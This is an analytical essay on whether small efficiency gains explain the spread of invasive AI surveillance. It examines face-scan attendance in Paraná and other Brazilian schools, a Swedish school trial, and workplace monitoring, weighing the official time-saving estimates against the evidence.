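# Small efficiency gains and the spread of invasive AI

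## What exactly is being claimed?

Teachers in Paraná, a state in southern Brazil, can take attendance with a phone instead of reading out names. *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, 2026) describes a lesson there that begins with the teacher taking several photographs of the room. Software on a remote server finds each face, compares it with a database of pupils and sends back a list of names within seconds. The app marks the pupils on the list present and the rest absent. The state began using the system in 2023 and had it in more than 1,700 schools by March 2026. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has investigated how the state's education department handles children's biometric data, and issued a decision in 2026.

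Employers and universities have comparable systems, such as software that logs what staff do on their computers and cameras that watch exam candidates at home. A common account of how they spread is that an institution adopts one to save a little time or money. The drawbacks also look small, and few people object. The institution then finds further uses for the system, and people who have grown used to it object less to the next one. This account combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false.

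### How a phone takes the register

Crepaldi, Morgado and Spolon (2025), in *Solução de reconhecimento biométrico facial como estratégia para otimizar o processo*, describe the system and their test of it in one school in the city of Cascavel. The school photographs each pupil and files the picture under the pupil's enrolment number in a database owned by Celepar, the state's IT company. In class, the teacher arranges the pupils so that every face shows and takes one to four photographs. The app sends these to the servers of a contractor, Valid, where software crops out each face, turns it into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of enrolled pupils. The software returns the enrolment numbers of the pupils it recognises. The teacher corrects the list by hand and closes the register, and Celepar keeps the records for a year for auditing.

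The numerical code is called a biometric template. According to ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018), a software vendor's glossary, comparing two templates yields a similarity score, often between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted only by knowing how that vendor's scores are distributed. Somebody has to choose a threshold, T, and the software treats two templates as the same person if they score T or more. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* gives the standard names for the two possible errors. A false non-match is a failure to match two images of one person, and its rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below T. A false match is a match between images of two different people, and its rate is the share of different-person pairs that score T or more. Raising T reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

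Ingrid Adam, a guidance counsellor in Paraná, told Schmidt and Coelho about a girl who was marked absent from a lesson she had attended. The software had either missed her face or failed to match it. When Adam raised this with the teacher, he said he had not marked the girl absent; he had used the camera, and it had shown no problem.

Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) distinguishes verification, which checks one face against one record, from identification, which searches for a match among many. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face is verification, while the Paraná roll call is identification because nobody tells the software whose face is whose.

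A search gives the software many more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, and treat the comparisons as independent. The chance that a face not on a list of N people matches somebody on it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N. For a class of 40 that is about 0.4 per cent. For the 1,187 pupils at the Cascavel school it is about 11 per cent, and a search of a million faces would produce around 100 false matches. Good software does much better than this invented rate. The US standards agency NIST (2019) found that, with good portrait photographs and a list of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 per cent of searches. But for at least 5 per cent of images the correct match scored so low that a person had to judge it.

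Identification also needs a collection of everybody's templates, whereas verification can work from a single template on the person's own card or phone. Whoever holds the collection can search it with other photographs.

### What the terms mean

Invasive automation is software that identifies, tracks or judges people in ways they would ordinarily expect an institution not to. The term is narrower than surveillance, which Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines as routine, systematic attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. That definition would also cover many practices that nobody minds.

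Expectations are a better guide to what is invasive than how a procedure feels. The American sociologist Gary Marx (2006), in *Soft Surveillance*, notes that "invasive" can refer to crossing the body's boundary, to what a search reveals, to the relationship between the parties or to the place. A procedure can be invasive in one of these senses but not in another. A mouth swab for DNA is quick and painless, and people generally do not feel it as invasive, yet it discloses facts about relatives who never agreed to it. Expectations change, however. Once pupils expected face scans, the scans would no longer count as invasive, just when the spread of invasive AI was complete. The sensible fix is to use the expectations people had before the system arrived.

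A small efficiency gain is a modest saving of time, money or effort on a routine task, measured against the best less intrusive alternative. Celepar compared its photographs with a teacher marking names in the existing digital register, which it estimated took seven to ten minutes a day. The gain would be smaller compared with a quicker register that used no camera.

Function creep is the growth of a system's uses beyond the purpose for which an institution introduced it. *The Concept of Function Creep*, by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, adds that the change must be hard to notice and open to dispute. Normalisation occurs when exposure to a practice makes people regard it, or something more intrusive, as ordinary. Either process can occur without the other.

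### Four claims in one

The common account breaks down into these claims:

1. Entry: most intrusive systems enter institutions with convenience as the stated reason.
2. Acceptance: that reason is what gets them accepted.
3. Growth: their uses later grow.
4. Normalisation: people who live with them come to accept more.

A small efficiency gain can explain why an invasive system is introduced without explaining why people accept it. Paraná's education department gave efficiency as its reason, but it also confirmed to Schmidt and Coelho that an earlier enrolment form, which it says it has since corrected, gave parents no way to refuse the use of their children's images. Those parents' compliance is not evidence that the saving persuaded them. In Serbia, according to Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, investigators found cameras capable of face recognition in schools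 only by going through procurement data. It is hard to see how any public reason could have led people to accept those cameras.

The use of a surveillance system can grow even if the system was not introduced for convenience. Denmark set up its police DNA database in 2000 for security, to cover crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes how the police on the island of Bornholm began using it against burglars within months. The law barred them from registering people charged with burglary, but it let them store unidentified traces from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could read DNA from cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all the others combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars too. This growth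 did not require any change in public attitudes, since the police took the early steps themselves.

A convenience system may also fail to grow. Vandré Alexandre, a teacher and union leader in Paraná, told Schmidt and Coelho that officials insist on the camera roll call at the start of each school year and later stop asking for it. (The department says teachers may choose whether to use it.)

The whole story is true only if all four claims are. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole story about 24 per cent. Each claim also needs different evidence. To test entry, a researcher would have to list the systems that institutions adopted, including those that never made the news, and sort them by the reason for adoption. To test acceptance, the researcher would have to find out whether people would have agreed to the same system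 for a different reason, or for none. Testing growth requires following systems over the years, including those that shrank or closed, and testing normalisation requires measuring attitudes before and after exposure.

Writers on the subject have often skipped this work. A 2024 review of research on pandemic surveillance, *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, counted 30 authors who warned of creep and found the discussion largely speculative. Many reasoned from earlier emergencies, such as the aftermath of the September 11 attacks.

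The claims also have different practical consequences. If growth and normalisation are real, a risk assessment has to account for them whether a system was introduced for convenience or for security. The claims about entry and acceptance affect which proposals should get the closest review. If invasive systems usually enter as small conveniences, proposals that seem too minor to review deserve more attention than they get.

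### Stated reasons and motives

A stated reason is the purpose an institution gives publicly for a system. Five kinds cover most cases. The one at issue here is convenience and saving, such as saving teachers' time in Paraná. Another is fraud control, which means checking that people are who they say they are and are entitled to what they receive. The Indian state of Karnataka plans face-scan attendance in more than 52,000 schools, and has linked it to the database that verifies who receives free midday meals. Marx (1986), in *The Iron Fist and the Velvet Glove*, describes an older and cruder check, in which a nursing home resident in Massachusetts lost her medical assistance when a computer compared welfare records with bank records. The comparison showed too much money in her savings account, but could not show that the money was for her burial, which the rules exempted.

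Safety and security covers police databases and door-access systems, such as the face recognition that a Texas school district installed across 32 entryways. Emergency covers measures that a government introduces in a crisis and presents as exceptional, such as digital tracking during the COVID-19 pandemic. Legal duty applies where an institution says that a law or regulation requires the check. Brazil's Bolsa Família programme, which pays cash to poor families, requires pupils over six to attend at least three-quarters of their classes, which means that someone has to keep reliable attendance records. A school could cite that rule to justify a camera, though a paper list can also meet it.

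One system often has several of these reasons at once. Schmidt and Coelho report that Paraná justified its system by administrative efficiency, not a dropout crisis. The state cited an OECD study in which Brazilian teachers spent a third of each lesson on tasks other than teaching. Officials also told the regional newspaper Diário do Noroeste that taking a few photographs is much faster than calling out names. But Crepaldi and colleagues, working from Celepar's tender and announcements, list controlling dropout among the aims, along with identifying pupils and ensuring that they attend. The education department also wanted a reliable indicator for its target of 90 per cent attendance, and Celepar advertised the chance to check that records were authentic. A researcher could therefore classify the system under convenience or attendance control, depending on which of these sources they read.

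The motive is a separate question. Renato Feder, who took charge of the state's schools in 2019, was a technology entrepreneur who had written a book attacking waste in Brazilian education. Innovatrics, the Slovak company whose software does the matching, had a product to sell and advertised an 80 per cent saving in roll-call time. Neither fact shows that the official reason was insincere. People who choose a system usually have several aims, and they have some incentive to state the one that will meet least resistance. A count of stated reasons can therefore test the entry claim, which is about what institutions tell the public, but even a lopsided count would not show that convenience drove the decisions. The count should also include every reason an institution gave, with its date, because reasons given after the contract may be meant to defend it.

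### Where the idea comes from

Most of the common account is already in Marx's work. In the 1986 essay he argued that George Orwell's picture of control by force had led people to overlook gentler forms of control, which they often enter voluntarily and do not think of as surveillance. He also observed, without offering measurements, that younger people had grown up with x-rayed luggage and cameras in banks and saw them as normal.

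Three years later, Marx (1989) warned of "surveillance creep", in which a technology introduced for limited purposes quietly outgrows them, in *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes*, a Los Angeles Times column on police DNA databases. Once a system exists, he argued, each extra person or use costs less, the first use sets a precedent, interest groups lobby for more, and agencies gather information as a kind of insurance. His examples support the growth claim much better than the entry claim. Lie detectors had started with national-security violations, drug tests with nuclear power plants, and video cameras with prisons and high-security areas. All of them spread from security into ordinary life, whereas a school roll call that ends up serving the police moves in the opposite direction. Marx also mentioned retreats, such as the fall in the FBI's domestic national-security investigations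 after Watergate from thousands to fewer than 50 a year, but he thought these were exceptions. He may have been right, but a list of striking cases cannot show how common retreats are.

DNA became the standard example. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and the law professor Lori Andrews used Marx's phrase in the title of a journal article, *DNA identification and surveillance creep* (1999). Later cases came from medicine as well as policing. *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics* traces how samples from the routine screening of babies ended up being used for paternity tests, unrelated research and law enforcement. Bøge and Lauritsen complain that scholars mostly use the word "creep" to criticise and seldom study how it happens. They argue that nothing spreads by itself, because people have to adopt a system and fit it to their purposes, and they may fail. The European Union,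 for example, planned to link its members' police DNA databases by August 2011, but incompatible software, differing DNA profiles and reluctant parliaments caused problems, and the network was still only partly working five years later.

Marx emphasised convenience in his writing on "soft surveillance", his term for collecting personal information through persuasion, rewards and ease where the authorities once used compulsion. He argued that searches used to be limited because searching everyone cost too much, the law forbade searches without cause, and people found them offensive. Cheap and painless methods weaken the limits of cost and offence even where the law stays the same. Liberty would then disappear "by accretion", he wrote, and he named fear as a cause alongside convenience.

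In his 2018 New York Times essay *The Tyranny of Convenience*, Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, made the broader case that convenience may be the strongest force in the lives and economies of rich countries. He describes an effect much like normalisation, in which washing by hand seems irrational to people who have owned a washing machine, even where it is cheaper. He does not think convenience is bad in itself, and says it most helps the people with the most drudgery to escape. In a more recent interview, *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, he applies the idea to companies such as Amazon, which keep customers because small frictions make it tiresome to shop elsewhere.

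Wu's examples are mostly of people making their own lives easier. In a Paraná classroom, the state chose the app, the teacher saves time, and the pupils have their faces scanned. His argument may explain why an official or teacher would like the app, but it does much less to explain why a pupil or parent would put up with it.

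## Why do schools scan faces to take attendance, and how much time does it save?

*Tecnologias de vigilância e educação* (Tavares, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research centre InternetLab, found 15 face recognition projects in Brazilian public schools, all of which aimed to automate attendance registers. The reasons for wanting automatic registers were mixed, though, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that these systems enter schools as conveniences.

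### Fifteen Brazilian projects

The researchers typed phrases such as "facial recognition" and "public school" into Google, Yahoo and Bing and read the first four pages of results from each. They also searched national news sites. They then researched the 15 projects they found using local news, official websites, spending records, freedom-of-information requests to the authorities and interviews with officials. They describe this as a first analysis, not an exhaustive one.

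InternetLab's list leaves out Paraná. The state's education department ordered face-scan registers in pilot schools in July 2021, according to *Reconhecimento facial nas escolas públicas do Paraná* (Israel, Firmino and colleagues, 2023), and by May 2023 the system had reached 1,667 schools. The three cities on the list that had finished installing their systems (Betim, Goiânia and Jaboatão dos Guararapes) had 530 schools between them. A search that missed Paraná probably missed smaller projects too. It also favours projects that officials announced or that were disputed in the press, so it would rarely turn up hidden cameras like the ones in Serbian schools. The list is decent evidence of the reasons authorities give when they speak openly, but weak evidence of how common each reason is across all schools.

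Tavares and colleagues sort the reasons into school management, truancy and security, and name the places that gave most of them.

| Stated reason | Places named |
|---|---|
| Registering attendance | All 15 |
| Security | 8: Mata de São João, Itanhaém, Potirendaba, Porto Alegre, Fortaleza, Águas Lindas, Betim, Xaxim |
| Truancy and dropout | 6: Fortaleza, Potirendaba, Rio de Janeiro, Morrinhos, Mata de São João, Goiânia |
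| Planning school meals | 3: Mata de São João, Morrinhos, Betim |
| COVID-19 checks | 2: Porto Alegre, Fortaleza |

The eight places under security are introduced as examples, so eight may be a minimum.

All 15 places used these systems to register attendance, but not necessarily for convenience. One reason to use them is to spare teachers the roll call, though the researchers report this argument for automatic registers in general, without saying which places made it. Another, which four places mentioned, is to tell parents when a child is missing. A third is to stop parents from persuading a school to write off excess absences.

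Eleven of the 15 places are listed under security, truancy or both. Attendance might have been the only purpose in the other four: Tocantins, Jaboatão dos Guararapes, Angra dos Reis and Santos. Santos dropped its project after a test, and Angra dos Reis did not say how far its project had got. Jaboatão told the researchers that its system only recorded attendance and did not control entry, but also said that the system had kept out pupils from other schools and people who were not pupils.

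Security and truancy were also early reasons for scanning faces. In 2016 a federal deputy, Marcelo Aguiar, proposed a law requiring Brazil's public schools to take attendance by face scan. He argued that this would reduce dropout, reassure parents, help keep strangers out and send attendance records automatically to the local child protection councils. He also cited better administration, but did not lead with it. The lower house's education committee rejected the bill the following year. Its rapporteur pointed out that many school systems lacked the necessary technology, and that some could not afford to build libraries or repair toilets.

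The Brazilian evidence partly supports the entry claim. Authorities nearly always present the camera as a way to do an ordinary administrative job, but they usually also cite control or safety.

### What the register makes possible

InternetLab found that the authorities collect pupils' biometric data through the attendance register, then use the same database for other purposes. For example, a city that wants to keep strangers out of its schools first needs pictures of the people who belong there. Taking attendance gives it a reason to photograph every pupil and keep the pictures up to date.

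Schools did not always collect pupils' data for the face-scan register. Goiânia took it from an older school-management database. But once a database of face templates exists, adding another use mostly costs only the new software and cameras, as Marx argued about surveillance systems in general. Saving a few minutes may be enough to justify the first use, and the database is then almost free for later ones.

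Schools also differ in how long they keep pupils' data. Jaboatão, Goiânia, Morrinhos, Betim and Xaxim said they keep it after pupils leave, while Tocantins and Itanhaém said they delete the face data. A school does not need a former pupil's face data to take attendance, so keeping it saves no additional time.

Small administrative savings evidently do not keep every project going, since five of the 15 had ended by the time of the study. Potirendaba, known as the pioneer, started in 2015 and stopped in 2017 after a change of mayor, because a contractor's cloud service held the data. In Rio de Janeiro, the city's audit court suspended the tender because officials had not justified buying 368 biometric devices. Fortaleza stopped after two civil-society groups asked why it had not assessed the risks. Santos and Porto Alegre did not give reasons.

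Routine reasons for scanning faces, such as managing school meals, can call for very different amounts of intrusion. Officials in Mata de São João, Morrinhos and Betim wanted attendance figures so that school kitchens would not cook too much food, but a teacher can provide those figures by counting the children. Karnataka's planned system concerns who gets the meal, which a headcount cannot establish. Privacy International infers that a child's lunch there would depend on a face scan.

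How harsh the Karnataka scheme would be depends on what happens when the software fails to recognise a child. Four of the Brazilian authorities said that staff would then enter the attendance by hand and that an error would not keep a pupil out of school. With a similar rule in Karnataka, a child could still get lunch after a failed scan. In November 2026 Privacy International still described the Karnataka system as planned.

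Privacy International published that description with a world map of face recognition in schools, which records named schools, vendors, incidents and regulators' decisions. The map includes reports of nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. It covers uses such as registers, lunch queues, school gates and software that tries to gauge pupils' engagement. Privacy International built the map because nobody keeps a systematic global record, and it asks the public to send in more cases. The map is a good source of examples for all five kinds of reason, but it can't show how common each one is, because a case gets on the map when a campaigner, journalist or parent notices it.

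### The arithmetic of a Swedish trial

In autumn 2018, one class at Anderstorp upper secondary school in Skellefteå, a town in northern Sweden, tested three ways of taking attendance automatically. The head teacher, Jörgen Malm, said the main reason for the trial was the hours teachers spent on attendance, according to Euronews' *Facial recognition replaces class register in Swedish trial* (2019).

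In *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, fined a school board for using facial recognition to take attendance, partly because the board could have checked attendance less intrusively. According to the decision, a camera filmed 22 pupils for three weeks as they entered the classroom, and software compared them with pictures the school had taken beforehand. The data stayed on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. Parents gave explicit consent, and pupils could opt out.

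The board told the authority that taking attendance the usual way took ten minutes a lesson and that face recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year. Datacentre Solutions' *Tieto and Skellefteå municipality test facial recognition in a high school in* equates this to ten full-time jobs. The article is a reprint of a press release by the software company that ran the trial.

If each register takes ten minutes, 17,280 hours a year is 103,680 registers, or 576 a day over a 180-day school year. If every class had five lessons a day, the school would have needed about 115 classes, or roughly 2,500 pupils at 22 per class. Skolkoll's *Anderstorpsgymnasiet in Skellefteå*, a compilation of official statistics, lists 2,587 upper-secondary pupils in the whole municipality in 2021.

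The number is possible, but only with generous assumptions. Teaching groups may have been smaller than the test class, which would mean more registers, and teachers may have counted the time they spent following up absences. The result also depends heavily on the figure of ten minutes per register, or 27 seconds for each of the 22 pupils. If a register took two minutes, the same 103,680 registers would take 3,456 hours.

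The press release gives 17,280 hours as the time that teachers now spend on registration, and the board gave the same number as the time that face recognition would save. Both can be right only if the new system takes no teacher time, even to correct mistakes. The figure is best read as the most that any automatic register could save.

### Tags, apps and faces

Any automatic register would save most of that time, so face recognition should be credited only with the time it saves beyond what the other methods could. The school had also tested plastic tags and an app on pupils' phones. Pupils carried the tags, and a classroom receiver logged them as present.

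A large percentage of pupils forgot to bring the tags, according to Vale's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester. Gaidis, in *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by the Skellefteå Municipality School Board*, reports the same and calls the tags less invasive but impractical. Neither source gives the percentage.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a quarter of the class forget their tags each day, and that the teacher takes the board's own figure of 27 seconds to enter each of them by hand. That takes two and a half minutes, so the tags still save seven and a half of the ten, and even a flawless camera could save only the remaining two and a half. If half the class forgot, the camera could save five minutes. If pupils got used to carrying the tags, or clipped them to their bags as Gaidis suggests, the camera's saving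 would shrink towards zero.

The board's project report, which Datainspektionen quotes, listed as an advantage that a camera can easily register a whole class at once. Among the drawbacks it listed, the camera needed a fairly large number of pictures of each pupil and a clear view of everyone present, and a hat or headscarf could make the identification fail. A teacher would have to correct those errors too.

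One pupil can carry another's tag, a problem that cameras largely avoid. Tes' *Schools face new ID systems*, an article about British schools that were trying face machines in place of identity cards, reported teachers' complaints that pupils got classmates to swipe for them. John Dunford of the Association of School and College Leaders told Tes that such machines could be a good thing if they cut administration, but added that "you always seem to get queues behind security devices". A queue moves the waiting from the teacher to the pupils, whose time is not counted in an estimate of teachers' hours.

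The Skellefteå board's stated purpose for the trial was to register attendance more simply and efficiently, but it turned to reliability when it had to defend its choice. When Datainspektionen asked in 2019 how it had judged the trial proportionate, the board answered that it had to identify pupils with certainty to meet its legal duties on absence, and that a check had found errors in the manual registers. It also said that, of the methods tested, face recognition best met the demands of the law and the project. Reliability was not an entirely new reason, since a municipal official had earlier said that pupils would no longer have to worry about a teacher forgetting to log them. But the emphasis had moved from saving time to proving who was there, which face recognition does better than tags.

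### How many minutes in Paraná?

Paraná is a better place to measure savings because teachers there have used the system for years, but official estimates of how long the old roll call took disagree. In 2023 Claudio Aparecido de Oliveira, the education department's director of technology, said in a state news agency article reprinted by Diário do Noroeste that it took five minutes or more per lesson. With five lessons a day, that comes to at least 25 minutes a day, or about 83 hours over a 200-day year. Celepar's estimate of seven to ten minutes a day comes to 33 hours a year for each class, so the department's figure is two and a half times as high.

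Biometric Update's *Facial recognition used to streamline roll call in Brazil schools* attributes Innovatrics's advertised saving of up to 80 per cent to a case study in Paraná. But Israel and colleagues found the same figure in the procurement's terms of reference, which date from 2020, before the pilot began, so it could only have been a forecast then. The terms also cited a World Bank study in which Brazilian teachers spent 36 per cent of lesson time on managing the class. That share covers much more than the roll call, so it is little help in estimating how much time a faster register could save. If the roll call takes five minutes of a 50-minute lesson, an 80 per cent cut saves four minutes, or 8 per cent of the lesson.

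Celepar said its tests had cut the time needed to take the register to 30 seconds at most. The contract gave the servers up to six seconds to analyse a picture with up to 40 faces. That limit excluded the time taken to send the picture over the network and any processing on the teacher's device, so a contractor could meet it even if a poor connection kept the teacher waiting.

Crepaldi and colleagues tested the system 20 times in June 2023 with upper-secondary classes at the school in Cascavel. It made taking the register faster, but saved less time than the education department had announced. Internet speed and the pupils affected the results. The average precision was 91.1 per cent, below the level the contract required. If that means the software correctly identified 91 of every 100 pupils, a teacher with a class of 35 would have about three records to correct each time.

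Teachers' accounts are less favourable. *Percepção dos professores sobre a solução de reconhecimento biométrico facial para registro* (Crepaldi and Morgado, 2024) reports on a questionnaire sent to all 63 teachers at the same school in late 2023, which 25 answered. Three used the system regularly, 15 sometimes and seven never, although a resolution in May 2023 had required the state's teachers to use it. Fourteen said it did not make taking the register easier, and eight said it did. Seventeen said it usually missed more than five pupils.

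The answers about time cover only 15 of the 25 teachers. None finished within 30 seconds, five needed between 30 seconds and a minute, four needed two to three minutes, and six needed three to five. Compared with the official five minutes, the five fastest teachers did save 80 per cent or more, while the six slowest saved at most two minutes and perhaps no time at all.

Crepaldi and Morgado think that much of the trouble came from the equipment. The system works best on a phone, but seven teachers used the webcam on the classroom television kit, which has low resolution and is hard to move around, and two used a laptop. They also think resistance to new technology played a part. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't rule them out from a survey of one school that covers only the teachers who chose to reply. Still, the system is meant to save teachers time, and if it reliably saved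 them four minutes per lesson, it is odd that only three of the 25 used it regularly.

Teachers elsewhere in Paraná had mixed experiences. The state news agency quoted two at a pilot school in Curitiba, Eliane Vieira Lorenz and Matheus Henrique Reule, who liked the system and said it had improved over the first few months. Lorenz said it now recognised all her pupils. The teachers' union, APP Sindicato, told Israel and colleagues of many reports from early 2023 of the system being slow or freezing, so that teachers spent longer on attendance than before or had to start again by hand. The agency has reason to pick satisfied teachers and the union hears mainly from dissatisfied ones, so the tests and survey in Cascavel, despite their limits, are better evidence.

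The roll call may also not have been wasted time. Catarina de Almeida Santos, an education professor at the University of Brasília, told Tavares and colleagues that it helps teachers and pupils get to know one another and can lead to conversations about the histories behind pupils' names. She agreed that it takes a lot of time, but blamed overcrowded classes, which a camera doesn't reduce. APP Sindicato likewise called the roll call a moment of contact that schools need. Some of this is surely optimistic, since a teacher hurrying through 40 names has no time to discuss their histories. But to the extent that the roll call has value, the minutes saved overstate the gain.

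### The saving that needs no camera

In May 2023 the department announced another feature for the app, which would let a teacher reuse the register a colleague had taken by face scan in the previous lesson. The second teacher would check the list of pupils present, make any changes and confirm it, without taking a photograph.

Passing the first lesson's register on to later teachers could save more time than the camera does, and it also works when the first teacher takes the register by hand. Suppose a class has five lessons a day, a manual roll call takes five minutes, and checking a passed-on list takes half a minute. Calling the roll in every lesson takes 25 minutes a day. Calling it once and checking the list four times takes seven, a saving of 72 per cent. Scanning faces in every lesson would take five minutes if it achieved the advertised 80 per cent cut, which is two minutes less.

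If each scan took two to three minutes, as four of the teachers in Cascavel reported, five scans would take 10 to 15 minutes a day, and the manual register with reuse would be faster. A fairer comparison would let the camera system reuse its lists too. At the advertised speed, it would then need one minute for the scan and two for the four checks, which is four minutes a day less than the manual version. On these numbers, that is the most the cameras could save, compared with the 20 minutes a day that an 80 per cent cut implies.

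If later lessons reuse the first lesson's attendance list, the teacher has to notice when a pupil has left since then, whether a person or a machine made the list. The department accepted the risk of missing such pupils when it planned the feature, so it can hardly object to a manual version for that reason.

Compared with a well-designed manual register, the camera mostly adds evidence that the pupil was there. Oliveira wanted more precise records and said that nobody could answer the roll call for someone else. This benefits a department with an attendance target to meet, but it is a form of control and depends more on accuracy than on speed. The contract required no false positives and correct identification of at least 95 per cent of people on average. In practice, a teacher often has to add by hand the pupils the software missed, and the record then depends on the teacher's word again.

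## Why do employers monitor staff, and does it raise productivity?

Employers say they use some monitoring systems, such as finger-scanning time clocks, for convenience and others for quality, safety or output. The evidence that monitoring raises output is weak. A review that pooled 94 samples of workers found no improvement in performance on average and a small rise in stress. Monitoring seems to work best when tasks are simple and supervisors use the records to give feedback.

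### Clocking in with a face

The nearest workplace equivalent of the face-scan register is the biometric time clock. Serco Leisure, which operates leisure centres in Britain, introduced face and fingerprint scanning at 38 of them in May 2017, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and based staff pay on the records. A spokesperson said the company had wanted to make clocking in and out "easier and simpler" for employees and that they had responded well to the system, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*.

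Serco's second reason was control. It thought some staff could abuse its earlier methods, sign-in sheets and identity cards. For example, a colleague can swipe an absent worker's card, as British pupils did for their classmates.

The second reason, stopping cheating, was probably worth more to Serco. Suppose a card takes five seconds longer to use than a scan, and an employee clocks in and out on 230 days a year. The scan then saves 38 minutes a year, worth less than £8 at a wage of £12 an hour. If Serco lost more than 38 paid minutes per employee per year to cheating, stopping it was the bigger benefit. It is unclear whether Serco lost that much, since it did not show the regulator that abuse was widespread. The regulator counted more than 2,000 employees across the 38 sites, or around 55 at each, few enough for a manager to learn to recognise.

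In February 2024 that regulator, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven community leisure trusts to stop scanning staff for attendance. It had found the processing unlawful, according to its *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024). It pointed to cards and fobs as less intrusive ways to record attendance, and criticised Serco for not offering staff an alternative. If staff had no alternative, their use of the scanners for almost seven years is little evidence of whether they accepted them. Serco replied that outside lawyers had told it the system was permitted, and that the ICO had known about it for years before acting.

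In Illinois, using biometrics for convenience can cost an employer far more than it saves. The state's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, and lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation. The hamburger chain White Castle had employees scan a finger to see their pay stubs and use work computers. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan without proper consent could be a separate violation, which White Castle estimated could cost it more than $17 billion for about 9,500 current and former workers. In 2024 the legislature changed the law so that each person can recover only once. At $1,000 each, 9,500 people would recover $9.5 million.

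### What the tools record and what employers infer

A time clock collects data only a couple of times a day. Other kinds of electronic monitoring collect much more.

| Tool | What it records | What the employer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Face or fingerprint clock | A biometric template and the times of arrival and departure | Who worked, and for how long |
| Location check | The position of a phone or vehicle | Whether someone is where the job requires |
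| Activity log | Keystrokes, mouse movements, websites and apps | Whether someone is working |
| Scoring | The number of tasks and the time each took | Who is fast, slow or idle |
| AI that reads, watches or listens | Messages, screens, camera pictures or speech | Whether someone is attentive, polite or productive |

The order is roughly from mild to intrusive, depending on what one counts as intrusive. An employee can leave a work phone at the office but cannot change a fingerprint after it leaks.

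Monitoring records are usually more reliable than the conclusions managers draw from them. A keystroke log may be accurate and still mislead a manager about a lawyer who spends an hour reading a contract. The Associated Press report *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a similar problem with scoring employees. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, saw patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease and often needed an interpreter to talk to them. Her managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Interpreting makes appointments longer, so these measures could easily make a careful pharmacist look slow.

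AI lets employers monitor things they could previously check only by sending somebody to look or listen. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot that runs in cashiers' headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), it tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, and warns them when a soda fountain is running low. A manager could always have listened near the till, but not to every order. Marx's point that cost once limited searches applies here too.

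Patty combines two functions that Burger King could have kept separate. The soda warning saves a little trouble and needs only a sensor on the machine, while checking cashiers' courtesy requires a microphone that listens to them all day. Someone assessing the headset as a single product might credit the microphone with savings that come from the sensor.

Home workers can face even closer monitoring. Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who worked remotely for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions, alleges in a New Jersey lawsuit that the company fired her after she objected to software called Sentinel AI. The software photographed her through her webcam every three minutes, or about 160 times in an eight-hour day, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). Her doctor cited anxiety and lupus flare-ups. No court has yet tested her claims.

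Bussewitz reports that researchers at three US universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of outside companies, including data brokers, without clearly disclosing it.

### How common is monitoring?

The best international figures come from a survey by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) asked 6,047 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 tools for "algorithmic management", meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools and 76 per cent said it had ten or more, according to the OECD's *AI and work*. In the four European countries, the share with at least one ranged from 76 per cent in Italy to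 81 per cent in France, and firms most often had three to five. The Japanese share was 40 per cent, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026).

These adoption figures overstate how common invasive automation is. Software that only assigns tasks or draws up a rota counts as algorithmic management, though most employees would expect an employer to use such software. A firm also counts as an adopter however few of its staff the tool affects. The number of tools per firm is more informative, since a firm that uses ten of the 15 tools is unlikely to be using only rota software.

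Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, surveyed nearly 1,300 US workers for the research organisation Equitable Growth (2024), and 69 per cent reported at least one kind of electronic monitoring. According to his later report for Equitable Growth (2026), 52 per cent reported device monitoring, 45 per cent cameras, 37 per cent productivity monitoring and 27 per cent location tracking. These shares add up to 161 per cent, so if they cover every kind in the survey, the average monitored worker reported more than two.

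With a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 69 per cent would be about 2.5 percentage points. The wording of the questions probably matters more. Some of the cameras may be ordinary shop security cameras pointed mainly at customers, in which case the total would overstate staff monitoring. But workers can report only the monitoring they know about, and software that logs activity in the background is easy to miss.

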